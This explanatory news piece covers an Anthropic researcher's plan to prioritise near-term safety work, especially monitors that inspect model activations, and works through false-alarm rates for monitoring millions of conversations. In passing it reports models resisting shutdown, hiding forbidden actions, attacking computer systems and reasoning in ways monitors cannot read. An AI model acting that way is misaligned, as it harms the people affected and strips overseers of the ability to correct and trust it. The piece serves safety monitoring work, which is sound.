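On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said the Anthropic team would focus more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research on how models think.

One stated reason is that models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This weakens one of DeepMind's easy methods, which is to read the model's reasoning. That was enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, but a later model might not write down the reasoning that explains its behaviour. Lindsey therefore wants better monitors that inspect activations directly.

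Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wants to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what led to its decision, and to explain this clearly to the public. This requires people who can reconstruct a single incident from incomplete evidence and write about it for non-specialists.

Lindsey considers it more urgent to evaluate, deploy and improve monitors. Even an accurate monitor can raise many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve serious misbehaviour. If it catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and 95 real ones. Someone has to decide which alarms to investigate, keep the monitor fast, and check that it still works after each new model is trained.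 These tasks are probably closer to the work described in Anthropic's April 2026 advert for engineers than to analysing a single circuit.
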